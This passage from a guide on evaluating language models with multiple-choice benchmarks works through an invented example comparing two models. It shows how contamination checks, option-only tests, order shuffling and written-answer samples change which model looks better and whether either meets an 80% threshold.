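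Evaluators also need to repeat the option-only test when a stronger model appears, because it may use cues that earlier models did not. Repeating the test takes little effort, but fixing the problems it reveals will change the benchmark and make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Version numbers, which the International Network recommends for evaluations, prevent confusion between the two sets of scores, and retesting a few older models shows how much the revision changed the results. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide at the start when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

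### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer building inspectors' questions about fire-safety rules. It must choose between models A and B, and it will use the winner only if it is confident that the model can answer at least 80% of such questions in writing.

Examiners write a pool of four-option items, and specialists remove those with faulty answer keys until 1,000 remain. Two models from other developers help find items with obvious cues. A second group of specialists checks 200 of the remaining items and finds errors in 4, or 2% (95% interval about 1% to 5%). The examiners publish a random 500 items with their answers and keep the other 500 private. A year later, after the developers have trained models A and B, the evaluators choose a prompt using 40 separate practice items.

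They then run all 1,000 items with the options in four orders, and repeat one order unchanged. They also run the private items without the question, again with the options in four orders, test whether each model can reproduce a hidden wrong option, and collect written answers to 200 private items that make sense without options. This takes 8,200 calls per model, about eight times as many as a single run. The table gives the invented results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

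| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full score, published items | 90% (87–93%) | 84% (81–87%) |
| Full score, private items | 82% (79–85%) | 83% (80–86%) |
| Published minus private (points) | +8 (4 to 12) | +1 (−4 to 6) |
| Hidden option reproduced, published items | 12% | 3% |
| Hidden option reproduced, private items | 3% | 3% |
| Option-only accuracy, private items | 48% (44–52%) | 33% (29–37%) |
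| Answer changed when the order changed | 14% | 9% |
| Answer changed when the order stayed the same | 3% | 3% |
| Multiple choice, 200-item sample | 83% | 84% |
| Written answers, same sample | 67% (60–74%) | 76% (70–82%) |

The intervals treat each item as one observation, because four orders of the same item are not four independent questions.

A leaderboard that showed only the total would put A first, 86% to 83.5%, but A's lead comes entirely from the published items. Examiners split the pool at random, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain A's 8-point gap. The recall test also suggests that A has seen the published half. The evaluators therefore compare the models on the private items, where their scores are too close to separate them.

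Option-only accuracy suggests that A depends more on the options than B does. If a model guesses blindly when it does not know an answer, the private scores imply that A knows 76% of the answers and B knows 77%. If each model instead does as well on those items as it does when shown only the options, the estimates fall to 65% for A and 75% for B. The true figures could lie outside these ranges, because a model may use the options differently when it can also see the question.

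In the written sample, only B is right on 34 of the 200 items and only A is right on 16, so B leads by 9 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 16. The company can conclude that B is the better choice for written answers to questions of this kind.

These results do not show that B is good enough to use. Its written score of 76% is below the 80% threshold, and the lower end of its interval is 70%. With a sample of 200, a model would need to score about 85% for the lower end to reach 80%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would probably not help B, since its true score is more likely to be below 80% than above.
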